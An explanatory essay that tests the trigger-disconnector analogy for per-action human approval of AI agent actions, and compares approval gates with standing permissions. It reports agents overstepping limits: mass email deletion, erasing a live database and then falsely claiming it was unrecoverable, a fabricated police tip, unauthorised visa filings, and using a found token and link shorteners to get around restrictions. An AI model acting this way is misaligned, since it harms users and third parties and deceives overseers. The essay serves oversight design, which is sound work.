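# Does the trigger disconnector argue for human approval of every AI agent action?

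## How a disconnector works and what is argued from it

A disconnector is a part in a gun's trigger mechanism. After each shot, it breaks the link between the trigger and the parts that fire the gun until the shooter releases the trigger. The shooter must therefore release the trigger and pull it again to fire another shot.

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands and sending email. The person responsible for it can approve each action separately or give permission once for many actions. Someone who prefers separate approvals could cite the disconnector as a precedent. They could argue that guns are dangerous and the ordinary trigger mechanism allows only one shot per pull, so an agent should likewise be allowed only one action per approval.

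The disconnector's value as a precedent depends on what it does inside a gun and on what happens in guns without one, which people often get wrong.

### Pump shotguns

A pump shotgun usually holds its shells in a tube under the barrel, surrounded by a sliding handle called the fore-end. One hand works the trigger and the other works the fore-end. After each shot, the shooter reloads manually by sliding the fore-end back and then forward. Pulling it back throws out the empty shell and readies the firing mechanism. Pushing it forward loads a fresh shell and closes the action. Another pull of the trigger then fires the new shell.

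If a shooter holds the trigger back while pumping a gun that has a disconnector, the gun loads but does not fire. Some famous older designs do fire. The Winchester 1897 has no disconnector, and American Rifleman's *The Winchester Model 1897* (2020) reports that if the shooter holds the trigger down and works the slide, the gun fires as the bolt, the block that closes the rear of the barrel, locks into place. American Rifleman's *The Winchester Model 12* (2017) reports the same of the Model 12 as Winchester originally produced it. The Ithaca 37 also worked this way until 1975, according to American Rifleman's *A Look Back at the Ithaca Model 37 Shotgun* (2016). Shooters call the technique a slamfire. Winchester made more than a million of the 1897 over sixty years, and more than two million of the Model 12.

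A pump shotgun without a disconnector fires only once if the shooter holds the trigger back and does not work the pump, because no new shell reaches the chamber. The common claim that it fires continuously while the trigger is held is therefore wrong. ATF, the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, noted in a 2018 rule that the Ithaca 37 fires each new shell as soon as it is loaded, but that the shooter must load every shell by hand. The rule was later struck down in court over a different device.

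The slamfiring shooter supplies two kinds of input. The held trigger resembles a standing permission, which someone grants once and which covers many later actions until it expires or someone withdraws it. The pump stroke is a separate human act for each shot. Describing slamfire as one input followed by an unbroken stream of shots leaves out the pump strokes.

Without a disconnector, a shooter can fire a gun in the act of loading it. Closing the action with the trigger forward leaves the gun loaded, but the same hand movement fires it if the trigger is held back. The manual *Model 1897 Pump Shotgun* tells owners to take care for this reason, since the gun will go off if the trigger is back while a shell goes in. A disconnector separates loading from firing. *Disconnector*, a glossary entry from the US firearms industry's Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute (SAAMI), states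 that the part's purpose in a manually operated gun is to prevent firing without a pull of the trigger.

The slamfire's appeal was its speed, but even that seems to have been of little use. American Rifleman calls the Ithaca 37 nearly impossible to control when fired this way. It also attributes the 1897's legend as a First World War trench gun more to what the gun could do in theory than to its service. The gun was too long for the trenches, and its paper shells swelled when wet and caused malfunctions.

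"Slamfire" also names a malfunction in which the closing bolt sets off a cartridge. American Rifleman's *M1 Garand Slam-Fires* (1983) uses the word in this sense. The author's own rifle fired an extra round this way during rapid fire, and the accident shattered the stock. Nobody chooses such a shot, whereas a shooter who slamfires an old pump gun chooses to hold the trigger and work the pump. If the malfunction has a counterpart among agents, it is an action that runs although no permission covers it, and neither way of granting permission would fix that.

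### Semiautomatic rifles

A semiautomatic rifle reloads itself after every shot, so the pace of firing doesn't depend on the shooter working the action by hand. Only the disconnector makes the gun stop after one shot.

The US Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), a ruling on rifle accessories called bump stocks, describes step by step how the trigger, a spring-loaded hammer and the disconnector work in an AR-15-style rifle. Before the shot, the trigger holds the hammer back against its spring. Pulling the trigger releases the hammer, which swings forward and causes a single shot. The rifle then ejects the spent cartridge, loads a new one and drives the hammer back again. If the shooter is still holding the trigger back, the trigger can't hold the hammer, so the disconnector catches it and holds it until the shooter eases off. The hammer then slips off the disconnector just as the trigger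 catches it again, and the rifle is ready to fire another shot.

Releasing the trigger transfers the hammer from the disconnector to the sear, and the rifle cannot fire a second shot until this happens. The shooter cannot fire again by pressing harder or longer, only by releasing the trigger and pulling it again. In an automatic rifle, by contrast, the mechanism releases the hammer each time a new cartridge is in place, for as long as the trigger is held back.

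Shooters disagree about what the disconnector is for. A reader asked Shooting Illustrated to settle whether it is a safety or a device that limits a pistol to one shot per pull. *The Semi-Automatic Disconnector* replied that it has two purposes, one of which is to disconnect the trigger from the firing mechanism after each shot. SAAMI says its purpose in semiautomatic guns is "to prevent full automatic firing", but also uses the word for a device that stops a gun from firing before its action has properly closed. This second sense is irrelevant to the argument about AI agents, because it concerns the condition of the gun rather than how many human inputs a shot requires.

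There is little evidence of why manufacturers adopted disconnectors. SAAMI's definition describes what the part does for a gun's user, but not why any particular company began fitting one. American Rifleman gives a motive for the Ithaca 37, saying the company added a disconnector in 1975 "after prodding from corporate lawyers". That suggests the company was worried about liability, although the magazine mentions no lawsuit or accident behind the change. It also says that modern shotguns have dropped the 1897's ability to slamfire, but not why. None of these accounts compares injuries from guns with and without the part, so they cannot support a claim that manufacturers tried both designs and found one safer.

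### Human acts per shot

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented from the Supreme Court ruling, sorted these guns by what the shooter must do to fire again. Before automatic weapons, the shooter had to reload the gun and pull the trigger again. Later designs eliminated one or both of these steps. A semiautomatic reloads itself. The Ithaca 37 doesn't need a new pull if the trigger is held, but the shooter still has to reload it.

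The table shows how many acts a person must perform for each shot after the first. Moving the pump back and forward counts as one act, as does releasing the trigger and pulling it again.

| Arrangement | Reloading | New pull of the trigger | Human acts for each further shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump gun with a disconnector | By hand | Required | Two |
| Pump gun without one, trigger held | By hand | Not required | One: the pump stroke |
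| Semiautomatic | By the gun | Required | One: release and pull |
| Automatic, trigger held | By the gun | Not required | None, beyond keeping the trigger back |

The old pump gun and the semiautomatic each need one act per shot. Pulling the semiautomatic's trigger only fires it, whereas a stroke of the pump loads the next round and fires it only if the other hand is holding the trigger back. The semiautomatic is therefore better for someone who wants each shot to follow from a decision to shoot, even though its user does less physical work.

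Only the automatic in the last row doesn't require a separate act for each shot. SAAMI's *Glossary* defines an automatic action as one that keeps feeding, firing and ejecting while the trigger is fully depressed and cartridges remain. According to the same glossary, a semiautomatic action requires the shooter to release the trigger and pull it again for each firing cycle.

### AI agents and their permissions

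An agent works in a loop. The language model produces a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, edit a file or send a message. A program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next call. A task can take a handful of these calls or hundreds, and nobody has to type anything between them.

The surrounding program also lets a person control the agent, because it can hold back a call until someone agrees to it. A permission prompt is the message that asks a person to allow or deny an action before it runs. Under per-action authorisation, every action needs its own approval, which can't be reused once the action has run. A standing permission instead covers actions the agent has yet to propose.

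Commercial agents offer both. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a tiered system for Claude Code, the coding agent it sells. Whether an action needs approval, and what answering "yes, don't ask again" does, depend on the type of tool. Some prompts let the user approve one action, stop further prompts of that kind, or allow the action for the rest of the session. According to Anthropic, the two broader options appear only when the prompt can show everything they would allow; otherwise the user can approve the single action or write a rule by hand. A standing permission can allow more than the user realises, a problem that a trigger does not have, and this restriction limits the permission to what was on the screen.

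Users can also set rules before the agent starts. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, the software approves a tool call without asking anyone if the call matches an allow rule. If neither the rules nor an earlier check decides the call, the software asks for a decision at that moment, typically by prompting the user, though one setting denies the call without asking. Claude Code also has modes that set a general level of freedom, and users add rules on top of them. Anthropic notes that a rule denying a tool holds in every mode, including the one that bypasses permissions. These controls are outside the model, much as the disconnector is part of the gun, not the shooter, so they can block a forbidden call even when the model proposes it.

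The four arrangements in the table have rough counterparts in the use of AI agents. A user who types each instruction, gets one tool call from it, and approves that call before it runs is like someone with a modern pump gun, who both loads and fires each shot. If the user turns off the approval prompts but still types every instruction, the arrangement resembles the slamfire, because the permission stands but nothing happens until the user supplies the next step. An agent that works out its own next call and then stops for approval corresponds to the semiautomatic, which reloads itself but needs a new trigger pull for each shot.

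An agent working through a task after a single grant of permission is closest to an automatic gun, because it prepares and carries out each further action without any human act. The old pump shotgun is therefore a poor illustration of the danger of standing permissions. In a slamfire, the shooter doesn't have to pull the trigger again for each shot but still has to work the pump.

Even an automatic weapon is an imperfect match for a saved "don't ask again" rule, because the shooter has to keep pressing the trigger and the gun stops when the finger relaxes. Sotomayor suggested that makers of automatic weapons may require this continuous pressure for safety, since an accidental pull does less harm if the firing stops without anyone having to act. According to her, some early machine guns fired continuously after one pull of a trigger or push of a button. A saved rule is more like those guns,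 because it stays in force until someone ends it, even if the user looks away or forgets having saved it. Permission that expires with the session is a little closer to the held trigger because it ends without anyone revoking it, though a session can be long.

### The argument from analogy

The argument from disconnectors to agents appears to have no published source. The version here is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author. It runs:

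1. A disconnector ties each shot to a separate human input. (To be tested: what counts as one input.)
2. A tool call is to an agent what a shot is to a gun, a single action with its own consequences. (To be tested: what counts as one action.)
3. Separate inputs are worth requiring because, with each one, a person judges whether that particular action should happen. (To be tested: whether the input carries judgement.)
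4. Some of an agent's actions, like a shot, do harm that nobody can undo.
5. Under a standing permission, an agent takes many actions on one human input.
6. Where actions can do irreversible harm, each should have its own human judgement behind it, unless the cost of obtaining it is too high.
7. Therefore, unless the cost is too high, a person should authorise each action of an AI agent separately.

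The fourth and fifth premises are hard to dispute. A sent email cannot be taken back, and a standing permission by definition covers many actions with one input. The sixth is a value judgement that allows an exception, and people who favour standing permissions will mostly want to argue about that exception. Each of the three marked premises could be false independently of the others.

Premise 1 is ambiguous about what counts as an input. A similar ambiguity divided the Supreme Court over bump stocks. The majority and the dissent agreed about how the parts of a rifle move, but the majority counted movements of the trigger and the dissent counted the shooter's acts. In software, a person might approve a call by reading a prompt and clicking, by pressing the return key out of habit, or through a small script that answers yes to everything. The program registers an approval each time. All three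 satisfy premise 1 if an input is any signal that reaches the mechanism, but the script does not if an input has to be something a person does.

The second premise assumes that actions come in units, as shots more or less do. SAAMI defines a shotshell as a round containing multiple pellets, so one pull of a shotgun's trigger fires many projectiles. People still call this one shot, because they count cycles of the gun rather than projectiles. A tool call is a similar unit. One call might read a single line of a file, and another might run a program that deletes ten thousand files. A rule of one approval per call would treat them alike. The comparison with the gun doesn't settle whether that is a flaw in the rule or only a reason to define "action" more carefully.

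The argument depends most on its third premise, which the disconnector supports least. The part responds to the position of the trigger, so it ensures that the shooter's finger moved but not that the shooter thought. According to Sotomayor's dissent, an ordinary person with an AR-15 fires about 60 rounds a minute, and a professional sport shooter reaches 180, or one shot every third of a second. An M16 on automatic fires 700 to 950. The disconnector therefore makes a large difference to the rate and gives the shooter many more opportunities to judge whether to stop. But at three pulls a second, few of those pulls can express a fresh judgement about the target.

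The shooter also has an advantage over the person supervising an agent, because the shooter aims the rifle, whereas an agent selects its own next action. This strengthens the case for asking before each action, since whoever granted a standing permission did not know what the agent would later propose, while someone holding down the trigger of an automatic at least knows where the barrel points. It also makes the request harder to answer well. To approve a tool call with understanding, a person has to read it, work out what it would do and see how it fits the task, and they can click "approve" without doing any of this.

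The disconnector's documented history also gives little support to the idea that it settles the question because an industry with long experience of dangerous machines arrived at it. The one recorded motive is legal advice, and two of the best-known pump guns sold in their millions without the part. Nor does gun design treat a separate pull for each shot as right for every purpose. The user of an M16 can switch between one shot per pull and automatic fire, as the Supreme Court dissent observes, and the choice depends on the situation. Claude Code's permission modes give the user a similar switch. Other machines raise the same problem. For example, some factory presses have an antirepeat control, which allows only one stroke each time the operator works the press's control, even if the operator then holds it down.

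## The case for asking a person before every action

Supporters of per-action authorisation argue, independently of the gun analogy, that people have to grant standing permissions too early, before the agent has found out what the task involves. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no user can list in advance everything an agent will need to do, because new sub-goals appear during the work, outside conditions change and the agent revises its plan. Fixed rules can't fully make up for this, because the safety of an action often depends on what it means to the user. Their example is deleting all the temporary files in a project folder. A rule can recognise the file names, but judging whether the deletion is safe requires knowing how the user works.

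Asking for approval before each action lets the user decide once the details are known. When a user types "fix this bug", nobody yet knows which files the agent will want to change. Once the agent proposes a change, the user can look at the specific file and edit. The user also has information the agent lacks, such as which risks they accept or which folder they consider off limits but didn't think to mention. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can supply this information, however capable it is. They cite research in which letting agents ask users for clarification raised task success by up to 74%. That is a good reason to consult people, but most permission prompts invite only a yes or a no, rather than the explanation a clarifying question would invite.

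Stopping for approval between actions also limits the damage from one mistake. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that old email is junk and deletes five messages a second. A user who notices after a minute has lost 300 messages. If the agent must ask before each deletion, the user can spot the mistake in the first request, and a careless approval deletes only one message. This protection depends on the user recognising the mistake from the request, which is easier with a deletion than with a subtly wrong spreadsheet formula.

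Approving each action also makes responsibility easier to trace. If someone approved the exact email that went out, there is a record of who agreed to it. Someone who only gave an agent general permission to "handle my correspondence" can say with some justification that they never had that message in mind.

A second language model could instead check each proposed action against the user's request. Wang and colleagues object that the checker, like the agent, is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Text that misleads the agent may mislead the checker too. A person isn't open to that attack in the same form, although a hijacked agent could still describe a harmful action in innocent terms. The approval prompt therefore has to show the actual call as well as any summary the agent writes.

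Wang and colleagues also appeal to industry practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent works. But 16 let users set boundaries in advance, such as which folders the agent may touch, so at least ten offer both. These counts show that companies keep people involved, but they do not show why or support one method over the other.

### The approval gate

An approval gate is software that holds an agent's action until a person has agreed to that exact action. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for programmers, contains a detailed design. One of its examples is an agent that wants to publish a make-up quiz for a student. The process runs as follows:

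1. The agent prepares the action without carrying it out and submits it as a proposal.
2. The gate rejects proposals that are incomplete, that refer to a course or student that doesn't exist, or that the agent may never make. It records the rest in full. For the quiz, the record holds the course, the student, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and the conditions the action relies on: nobody has attempted the quiz and it is still unpublished.
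3. The gate computes a digest of the whole record, which is a short code that changes if any detail changes.
4. A person reads the record and decides. A yes attaches to the digest, along with the person's verified identity, the time and a random number that the gate will accept only once. It expires after 15 minutes.
5. Immediately before execution, the gate checks the details and conditions again. If the questions have changed or a student has already started the quiz, the gate stops and the agent has to prepare a new proposal.
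6. The gate marks the approval as used and carries out the action. It then writes a receipt, which records who approved what and what actually happened.

If nobody answers, the action doesn't run. UT Austin warns programmers never to treat an operator's absence as implied permission. When an action is blocked, the agent should briefly report why, describe the current state and propose a next step, so that the person can make a decision when they return.

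The gate allows an action only if it exactly matches the recorded content of an unused approval, and executing the action uses up that approval. The number of executed actions therefore can't exceed the number of approvals. Some approvals may go unused because they expire or conditions change.

The random number ensures that two identical actions need two approvals. Without it, two payments of the same amount to the same supplier could produce the same digest, and the gate could not distinguish a new approval from a reused one.

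The matching requirement can be strict. UT Austin asks students to imagine that someone approves the release of 120 people's grades and one score then changes. If the record covers the score file, the approval no longer matches and the gate must hold back all 120 grades. One approval can therefore cover a large batch.

A disconnector enforces the counting part of this rule by allowing only one shot per trigger pull, but it does not enforce the matching part. A trigger pull contains no record of what the shooter meant to hit, so it still fires the rifle if someone has stepped in front of the target. The gate would catch a comparable change if the record included the condition that changed and the change came before the final check.

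In this respect the gate guarantees more than the disconnector does, which is necessary because several minutes may pass between an approval and the action, whereas a shot follows the pull almost at once. Neither device checks whether the person decided well, so a shooter can still fire one shot at the wrong target, and a user can still approve and send one wrong email.

### The deleted inbox

Telling an agent to ask for approval is much easier than building a gate that enforces this, but Summer Yue's experience shows why it isn't enough. Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, was testing the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but when she connected it to her real one, it deleted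 more than 200 messages.

Yue gave a first-hand account in a thread on X on 23 February 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the thread and describes her screenshots, which show her ordering the agent by instant message to stop. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's later messages, which included an apology and a promise that it would not happen again.

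The inbox's size seems to have caused the failure. Dataconomy reports that it triggered a process that removed Yue's safety constraints, and LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* identifies the process as compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the surrounding software replaces the earlier part with a summary. An instruction left out of the summary no longer affects the model. The promise made afterwards could be lost in the same way, since it too was only text in a conversation.

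A gate between the agent and the mailbox would have held the first deletion for lack of approval, even though the agent had lost the instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who steps in once the agent is running may be too late. Wang and colleagues object similarly to rules that users write in a text file for the agent. The agent interprets those rules itself, which they consider no better than asking it to promise to behave.

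Yue's safeguard failed because nothing enforced it. A standing rule against deleting email, enforced outside the agent, would have saved the messages too, so the case is weaker evidence for asking every time than it may seem.

The same problem arose in July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit erased a live database during an 11-day project. According to UT Austin, the user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent had credentials for both the live database and the development copy. Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared. The agent then falsely reported that nobody could restore them.

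UT Austin's remedies include human approval of the exact database change, but also separate credentials and a check in code that would have enforced the freeze. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to overly broad access. On either account, better limits set in advance could have prevented the loss without asking a person for approval.

A gate outside the agent must also be impossible to bypass. Yan built one as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and receives every call before the tool does. If its classifier fails or cannot determine what a tool does, the proxy prompts the user instead of letting the call through. But a proxy controls only the calls that pass through it. An agent that has a password for the mail server could write a short program that contacts the server directly. It is safest for the gate to hold the credentials, so that the agent cannot act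 without going through it.

### The website incidents of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes things its models had done on real websites. They ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, and reached data that required an access token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

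The best-documented case comes from an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account at length. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police form there to claim that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

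Supporters of per-action authorisation can cite this as a strong example of how permission granted in advance can miss a case. Whoever wrote the instructions listed several kinds of misuse but did not foresee a page about a murder that had a form for submitting tips.

Other cases involved government services. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice versions of the site failed to load. They sent one in May and the rest in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

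This was probably the Georgia case that became public later in October. Wickert and Groves (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* that Anthropic confirmed Claude had accessed the data without anyone prompting it to. The company told them that the model took only total counts, not individual voters' records.

There is no sign that anyone had the chance to approve these actions. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions a request for human approval. The way Anthropic found the cases also suggests that nobody was asked. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company found most of them when it reviewed transcripts of past runs, and that the police tip went unnoticed until 28 September. A person asked to approve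 the tip could have caught it in July.

Apparently nobody was asked to approve what the agents did in these incidents, so they are not failures of human approval. A reviewer who saw an invented witness statement addressed to the police would probably have refused it. The database query would have been harder to catch, because it might have looked like any other request for data unless the approval prompt also showed where the access token came from.

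Anthropic responded with limits set in advance and automated review, without requiring human approval for every action. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built monitoring software that, in the company's own tests, blocked every case it had described. Omitting human approval makes sense for automated testing, since there may be nobody present to answer a prompt.

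### Reversible steps

Asking a person before every action is slow. Wang and colleagues note that a single coding task can produce dozens of approval prompts. For many steps, asking also seems pointless. If an agent edits a draft badly, the user can restore the earlier version, perhaps in less time than it takes to read a prompt.

UT Austin, whose gate is so strict, does not apply it to everything. Its slides sort actions by their consequences and by how easily someone can undo them:

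| Kind of action | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reading code, inspecting logs | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Reversible, on the agent's own copy | Editing files, running tests | Automatic, with a record of changes and a clean-up |
| Reversible, but shared with others | Proposing a draft change to shared code | Notify people |
| Consequential outside the system | Sending email, publishing grades | Human approval of the exact action |
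| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

This answers the objection by narrowing the claim. The defensible position is that a person should approve every consequential action. That position also fits the argument from the disconnector better, because the argument's fourth premise is about harm that nobody can undo.

Someone still has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. The query to the state database was a read, which looks like the safest kind of action. The table allows for this by requiring limited credentials, but the model in that case found an access token on a public page. A supporter of asking every time could say that sorting actions this way brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. That reply is persuasive for agents on the open internet, but much less so for an agent editing a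 copy of a file on a machine with no network connection, where even an unforeseen mistake can't spread far.

### Approving without understanding

A person can also approve something they don't understand, because many tool calls are technical. The digest guarantees that the quiz questions are the same ones the record described, but the person sees only a string of characters unless they open and read the questions.

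Supporters can reply that this is a fault in the prompt. UT Austin wants the person to see the action's targets, values and timing, because "approve deployment" gives them too little to judge. Yan's proxy goes further and uses a language model to label tools by what they can do, such as spend money, send a message or delete something. On 100 tools it had not seen before, the model matched human reviewers on the main kind of action 90% of the time, but on the complete set of labels only 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so agreement may be higher on ordinary ones. Still, a plain-language prompt that leaves out one of a tool's effects could mislead someone who would have been rightly suspicious of the technical version.

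The model also classifies each tool as a whole, without looking at the details of a particular call. It can identify that a tool sends messages, but not whether a particular message is going to the wrong person. A useful approval prompt needs both the plain description and the exact details of the call.

The objection does not automatically favour standing permissions either, because people can misunderstand those too, and each misunderstanding affects every action the permission covers. In Yan's experiment, people without a software background blocked more overreach (actions beyond the task they had given) when they approved each action than when they wrote standing rules, though they still let many wrong actions through.

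Poor understanding is a bigger problem for the argument about responsibility. If a person approves a command they had no realistic way to interpret, the receipt still records that they released it. It is hard to see why they should take all the blame when someone else designed the prompt and chose them to answer it.

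## The case for standing permissions

Someone who can't judge hundreds of technical requests in a row may still be able to judge one rule, such as "The agent may change files in this folder and nowhere else." That rule takes a minute to think through, and the surrounding software then applies it the same way to every action. Supporters of standing permissions argue that because human attention runs out, it is better used for setting such limits than for answering prompts.

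Supporters of standing permissions can also cite the disconnector in their favor. It limits the gun to one shot per trigger pull even when the shooter is tired or distracted, whereas a permission prompt protects nobody unless someone reads it. A rule that blocks every deletion is more like the disconnector because it holds however careless the user has become, although it limits the kind of action rather than the number.

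Developers seem to give more thought to large decisions than to small ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, and a plan contains more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that users approve prompts carelessly. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 33.6% of survey respondents said they skim permission requests, and the same proportion said they had become less careful over time.

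### Ten minutes or five hours

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers as they approved or refused actions proposed by an agent. With a conventional prompt, which gave a short description of the action, the median decision took 16.3 seconds. A fuller prompt repeated the user's original instructions and showed how earlier steps led to the action. It took 33.2 seconds. If an agent needs approval for each of 600 actions, the person supervising it spends:

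- with the conventional prompt, 600 × 16.3 = 9,780 seconds, or about 2 hours 43 minutes
- with the fuller prompt, 600 × 33.2 = 19,920 seconds, or about 5 hours 32 minutes

These totals are rough. They are based on a median, which doesn't show how long the slowest decisions take, so the first few hundred could take longer. But each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and people who make hundreds probably speed up. In Yan's experiment, participants who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, 600 actions take about 1 hour 19 minutes, though some of the time saved may come from reading less.

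Few agents need approval for everything they do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. At that rate, a job of 600 actions produces about 43 prompts, which take 12 to 24 minutes to answer.

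The sandbox, itself a limit that someone set in advance, therefore accounts for most of the time saved. The minutes still spent answering prompts are a weak reason to stop asking for approval. The bigger problem is that someone has to be there for each of the 43 prompts, which arrive at unpredictable moments over several hours.

### Work that runs overnight

An agent that needs approval overnight has to wait until somebody wakes up. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a reason for relaxing the tool's original settings, which required approval for every file change and command: "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has code changes ready for review by morning. Adobe uses agents to build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries. Some factory presses can also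 run continuously after a single start.

People at both companies still review the result, but not each step. This works for code, which doesn't affect customers until someone accepts it, but it wouldn't work for an agent that sends email all night, because recipients would have the messages before anyone reviewed them.

Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, people who use its automatic mode complete about 25% more code changes. The developers who chose the mode may already have been more productive, so the figure doesn't show how much the mode contributed.

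The number of people needed to approve every action grows with the number of agents as well as the length of their tasks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, predicts that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. It considers human approval of every action impossible at that scale and predicts that attempting it would make people less safe, because they would start approving requests by reflex.

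### The parts of a standing permission

A vague permission such as "deal with my invoices" gives the software nothing to enforce. Suppose a small company wants an agent to remind customers about unpaid bills. A usable permission would settle at least these points:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent may read invoices and send email, but not issue refunds or delete anything |
| Data | It may open the invoice folder, but not the payroll folder |
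| Recipients | It may write only to addresses on the customer list |
| Spending | It may spend up to $50 a week on postage for printed reminders |
| Rate | It may send up to 40 emails a day |
| Expiry | The permission ends on 31 March or after 500 emails, whichever comes first |
| Withdrawal | The owner or the bookkeeper can end it at any moment |

The company is invented, but published designs include similar limits. South proposes budgets, tiers of data and caps on how often an agent calls outside services. *Running Codex safely* describes the settings OpenAI uses for its own staff. Codex may write to known development folders and reach the network destinations its work normally requires. Some other destinations are blocked, and unfamiliar ones need approval.

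Each limit prevents a problem that the others don't. The customer list stops the agent from sending an invoice to a stranger, and the daily limit stops it from sending one customer 300 reminders. Expiry ends the permission if the owner forgets about it.

South recommends limiting the number of operations as well as the time, because a fast agent can do a lot before the time runs out. A limit on number makes standing permission less distinct from per-action authorisation, because a standing permission for 500 operations becomes per-action authorisation if the limit is cut to one and the operation is named. The company could start by allowing ten emails and raise the limit as it gained confidence.

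Software usually turns these limits into rules that allow an action, deny it or ask a person. Anthropic's Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one describes the action more precisely. If a user denies all commands for a cloud service but allows a harmless command that lists files there, Claude Code blocks the listing too. A mistake in the rules is therefore more likely to block something useful than to allow something the user meant to forbid. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a person decides whatever the deny and allow rules leave open.

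An ask rule only postpones the decision, so a standing permission saves attention only if the user is willing to commit to a yes or a no. In Yan's experiment, 81% of the standing rules that participants chose were ask rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably reduce the total time once setup was included. Setup should be more worthwhile for longer jobs, since the user does it only once.

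### One email from proposal to delivery

Suppose the agent wants to send a customer a reminder with an $800 invoice attached. A program that uses Claude Code's order of rules, and also enforces the company's other limits, would handle the call like this:

1. The agent produces a tool call that contains the address, the text and the attachment. The program holds it.
2. The program compares the call with the deny rules. It is not a deletion or a refund, and the attachment doesn't come from the payroll folder, so none of them matches.
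3. It turns to the ask rules. The owner wants to see any reminder about more than $10,000, and this one is for much less.
4. It looks for an allow rule and finds one that covers emails to addresses on the customer list.
5. It confirms that nobody has withdrawn the permission, that the end date hasn't passed and that the agent has sent fewer than 40 emails today.
6. It sends the email, adds one to the count and records which rule allowed it.

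If the address were not on the customer list, no allow rule would match and the program would prompt the owner. If this were the day's forty-first email, it would have to wait.

The rules can check an address or an amount, but they can't distinguish a polite reminder from a threatening one, so both would pass all six steps. A person who read the email would notice the difference, and a second language model might detect it, which is one reason companies have added automated review to their rules.

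### Narrow and broad permissions

A user who approves a test command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again creates a narrow permission. Anthropic explains that the saved rule covers that command, with any options that follow it, in future sessions in the same project. If the agent then tries to upload the project somewhere, the rule doesn't cover the upload.

A permission for any shell command is very different. The shell is a text interface for running almost any program on a computer, so this permission covers deleting files, installing software and sending data elsewhere. A rule that allows any program written in Python is about as broad, since a Python program can do all of those things.

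Many people choose broad permissions. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules for languages such as Python that allow nearly as much. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if those last two figures are percentages of all users, but about half did if they are percentages of rule writers.

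Anthropic published these figures to justify changing the product's default, and the 62% includes both people who saved a rule for one test command and people who turned off every prompt. But Trębacz and colleagues report the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users inside the company allowed every command that begins with "python".

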